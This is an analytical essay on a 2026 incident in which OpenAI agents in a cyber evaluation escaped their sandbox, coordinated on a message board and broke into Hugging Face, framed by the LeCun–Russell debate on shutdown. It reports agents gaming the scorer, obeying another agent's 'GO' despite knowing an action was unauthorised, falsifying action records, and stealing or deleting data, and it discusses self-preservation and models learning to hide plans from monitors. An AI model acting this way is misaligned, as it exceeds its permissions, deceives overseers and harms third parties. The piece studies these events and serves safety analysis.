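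The agents accepted termination only when it seemed useful. Early on, one tried to trigger a reset of its computer and never came back, and others quickly warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. This behavior largely matches Omohundro's account, which treats survival as a means to a goal, but fits badly with Russell's "very strong self-preservation instinct". One reluctant agent wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget, but it appears to have gone ahead anyway.

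However, a model continues to exist after one of its runs ends. Thousands of identical copies were working at the same time, so each had less to lose than the only copy would have had. Agents that gave up their runs for the group might still resist an attempt to switch off the whole group. Many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them without warning, in which case the incident doesn't show what they would have done if warned.

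### What training contributed

Goals and habits are hard to separate here because training may have produced both. OpenAI found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or test code, became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and training then reinforced it. The company also thinks agents learned to communicate without permission by generalising from exercises in which it had allowed them to work together.

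The agents' persistence made this worse, because they rarely gave up, and some took greater risks as they spent more effort on a hopeless task. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A habit of finishing tasks could explain much of this persistence and risk-taking without any calculation about the future, but it doesn't easily explain why an agent would abandon its own task to help strangers.

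Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were told which one method was permitted and warned that others would fail, and the agents discussed this rule at length. Unclear instructions therefore explain little of how the incident began. Once the agents reached the message board, though, they also received orders from each other. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it recognised that an action was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued.

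Some agents refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and left, and a few took destructive action to stop others from moving private data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in, though they had recognised that it was out of scope and unethical. Russell had said in his reply to Brooks that a machine might behave this way.

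The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They noticed no lies, but they couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

### LeCun and Russell on the same event

In an interview published on 1 October, Forlini asked LeCun about the rogue agents. LeCun said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and called the sandboxes that should have contained them "leaky and horribly designed". He said that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity and that the incidents were "totally preventable".

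According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Russell said the following month that the break-in happened because people asked the agents to do well on a cyber exam, and the agents decided the way to do well was to steal information from another company. He called this a significant loss of control and said similar events could easily happen in financial markets.

| | LeCun | Russell | OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues |
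|---|---|---|---|
| Why the agents did it | They did what people asked | They wanted to do well on the exam | They wanted a passing score and broke the rules to get it |
| What failed | The sandboxes | Human control of the agents | Security, monitoring and the agents' training |
| How serious it is | Totally preventable | A sign of worse to come | OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" |

LeCun and Russell explain the agents' behavior in almost the same way. Both say that people set the agents an objective and the agents pursued it. Russell has for a decade given this as the reason to worry, while LeCun offers it as reassurance.

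LeCun's sentence is true only if "asked" refers to the score that the agents were trying to earn, and in that case he has described value misalignment. It is false if "asked" refers to the instructions, because they allowed one method and the agents used others. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company investigated and blamed a failure of alignment as much as a failure of security.

LeCun's account of the incident doesn't deny the shutdown argument. He grants the goal premise, since the agents were pursuing something, and an important part of the means premise, since a leaky sandbox means they could act outside it. He also grants that the safeguards failed. The incident barely tested the remaining premise, about shutdown, but LeCun had already accepted it in 2019 for a machine with a bare objective and an unfinished task. He still maintains that competent people could have built safeguards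 that worked.

Russell's version has errors too. He repeated the early story about stolen information, although Wijk and colleagues had reported in August that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. He also said that agents "took control of a large part of OpenAI". According to the company, they gained administrator access to a research cluster, and its products and customer data were unaffected. The incident is better evidence for his warning about objectives than for the one about off switches.

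For the off switch, Russell relies on a scenario reported in Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*. AI systems shut down American air traffic control for several weeks, and the government then tries to take them offline. Russell said the systems would "probably not" go along with that. If they could, they might take over the internet, so that people could stop them only by shutting it down, which would cost tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps kill millions of people. "Probably" and "if they could" are more careful than his "necessarily" of 2019, because they allow for the premises about means and safeguards to be false.

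### Would anyone leave out the brakes?

In 2019 LeCun asked Russell why anybody would be so stupid as to build a car without brakes. In July 2026 OpenAI ran an evaluation of its agents without some of the safeguards it already had. It left out the safety instructions, automatic reviews and filters that it uses with the models it sells. It also had a system that checks agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

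OpenAI had a reason to test models that wouldn't refuse to hack. It wanted to find out what its models could do and which safeguards they would need, and it couldn't measure the hacking ability of a model that refused. It relied on containment to keep the agents from doing harm, and it had tested that containment, but the agents found gaps that nobody had known about. LeCun's phrase "horribly designed" may still be fair, since the company had allowed the agents to reach a shared service connected to the internet.

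LeCun's prediction about what people would do has failed. One of the world's leading AI companies ran a very capable system without safeguards it already had. LeCun now says that the laboratories are bad at security, but this criticism undermines his 2019 argument, which depended on capable designers being careful.

His claim that safeguards can work held up better. OpenAI later found that its normal safety instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. How much this large improvement helps depends on the number of runs. If one agent in 50 went wrong without the safeguards, 50,000 runs would produce 1,000 rogue agents, and a 100-fold reduction would still leave 10. A single agent started the message board, so 10 might be enough to start another unless monitoring caught them first.

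LeCun had also expected people to correct faults as they appeared, but here they were slow to do so. An agent left the first message on an earlier board on 12 May. An OpenAI team noticed such activity in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in July didn't grasp its significance. They closed one route and rebuilt the affected service, which wiped the board. Agents had a new board running by 8 July, the day the rebuilding was complete. The alarm that exposed the activity came 68 days after the first message. People had corrected the visible fault but had not changed the training that rewarded cheating.

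### Other incidents, and agents that tried to stop

The July case was unusual in scale, but there were others. *‘Significant loss of control’* describes four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September. All four occurred in security tests that Anthropic had mistakenly connected to the internet. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name similar to that of its invented target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, an internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.

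In the case most relevant to shutdown, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a stranger's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed. The system apparently tried to stop and couldn't, whereas Russell worried that a system would resist being stopped. A usable way to stop therefore matters as a safeguard even when the system cooperates.

Researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model reported in December 2025 that agents attempted to mine cryptocurrency without permission. This looks like instrumental convergence, but the attempt alone doesn't show what the cryptocurrency was for, or whether the agents had merely copied something common on the internet. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted an average of 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, above an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. Its figures depend on people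 reporting incidents, which they do more when the subject is in the news.

### Shutdown as the response

OpenAI's response relies heavily on being able to stop its agents. It now trains models to recognise a broken task and stop safely, which addresses both their habit of persisting and the incentive behind it. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The company wants shutdown in severe cases to eventually be fully automatic.

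For now, the agents are easier to monitor because they write openly. In July they tried to falsify the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that they wanted to disguise their reasoning, perhaps because they assumed that the scorer wouldn't use it. Russell told ERR Novaator in the autumn that agents had so far stolen data as naively as children robbing a bank. He said it was only a matter of time before they learned to cover their tracks, but didn't estimate how long that would take.

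Automatic shutdown may teach models to hide their plans to cheat. If a monitor stops every agent that writes about cheating, and training keeps rewarding finished tasks, agents that don't write down their plans will finish more tasks. OpenAI would then have trained its models to avoid shutdown, even if no model ever compared being on with being off.
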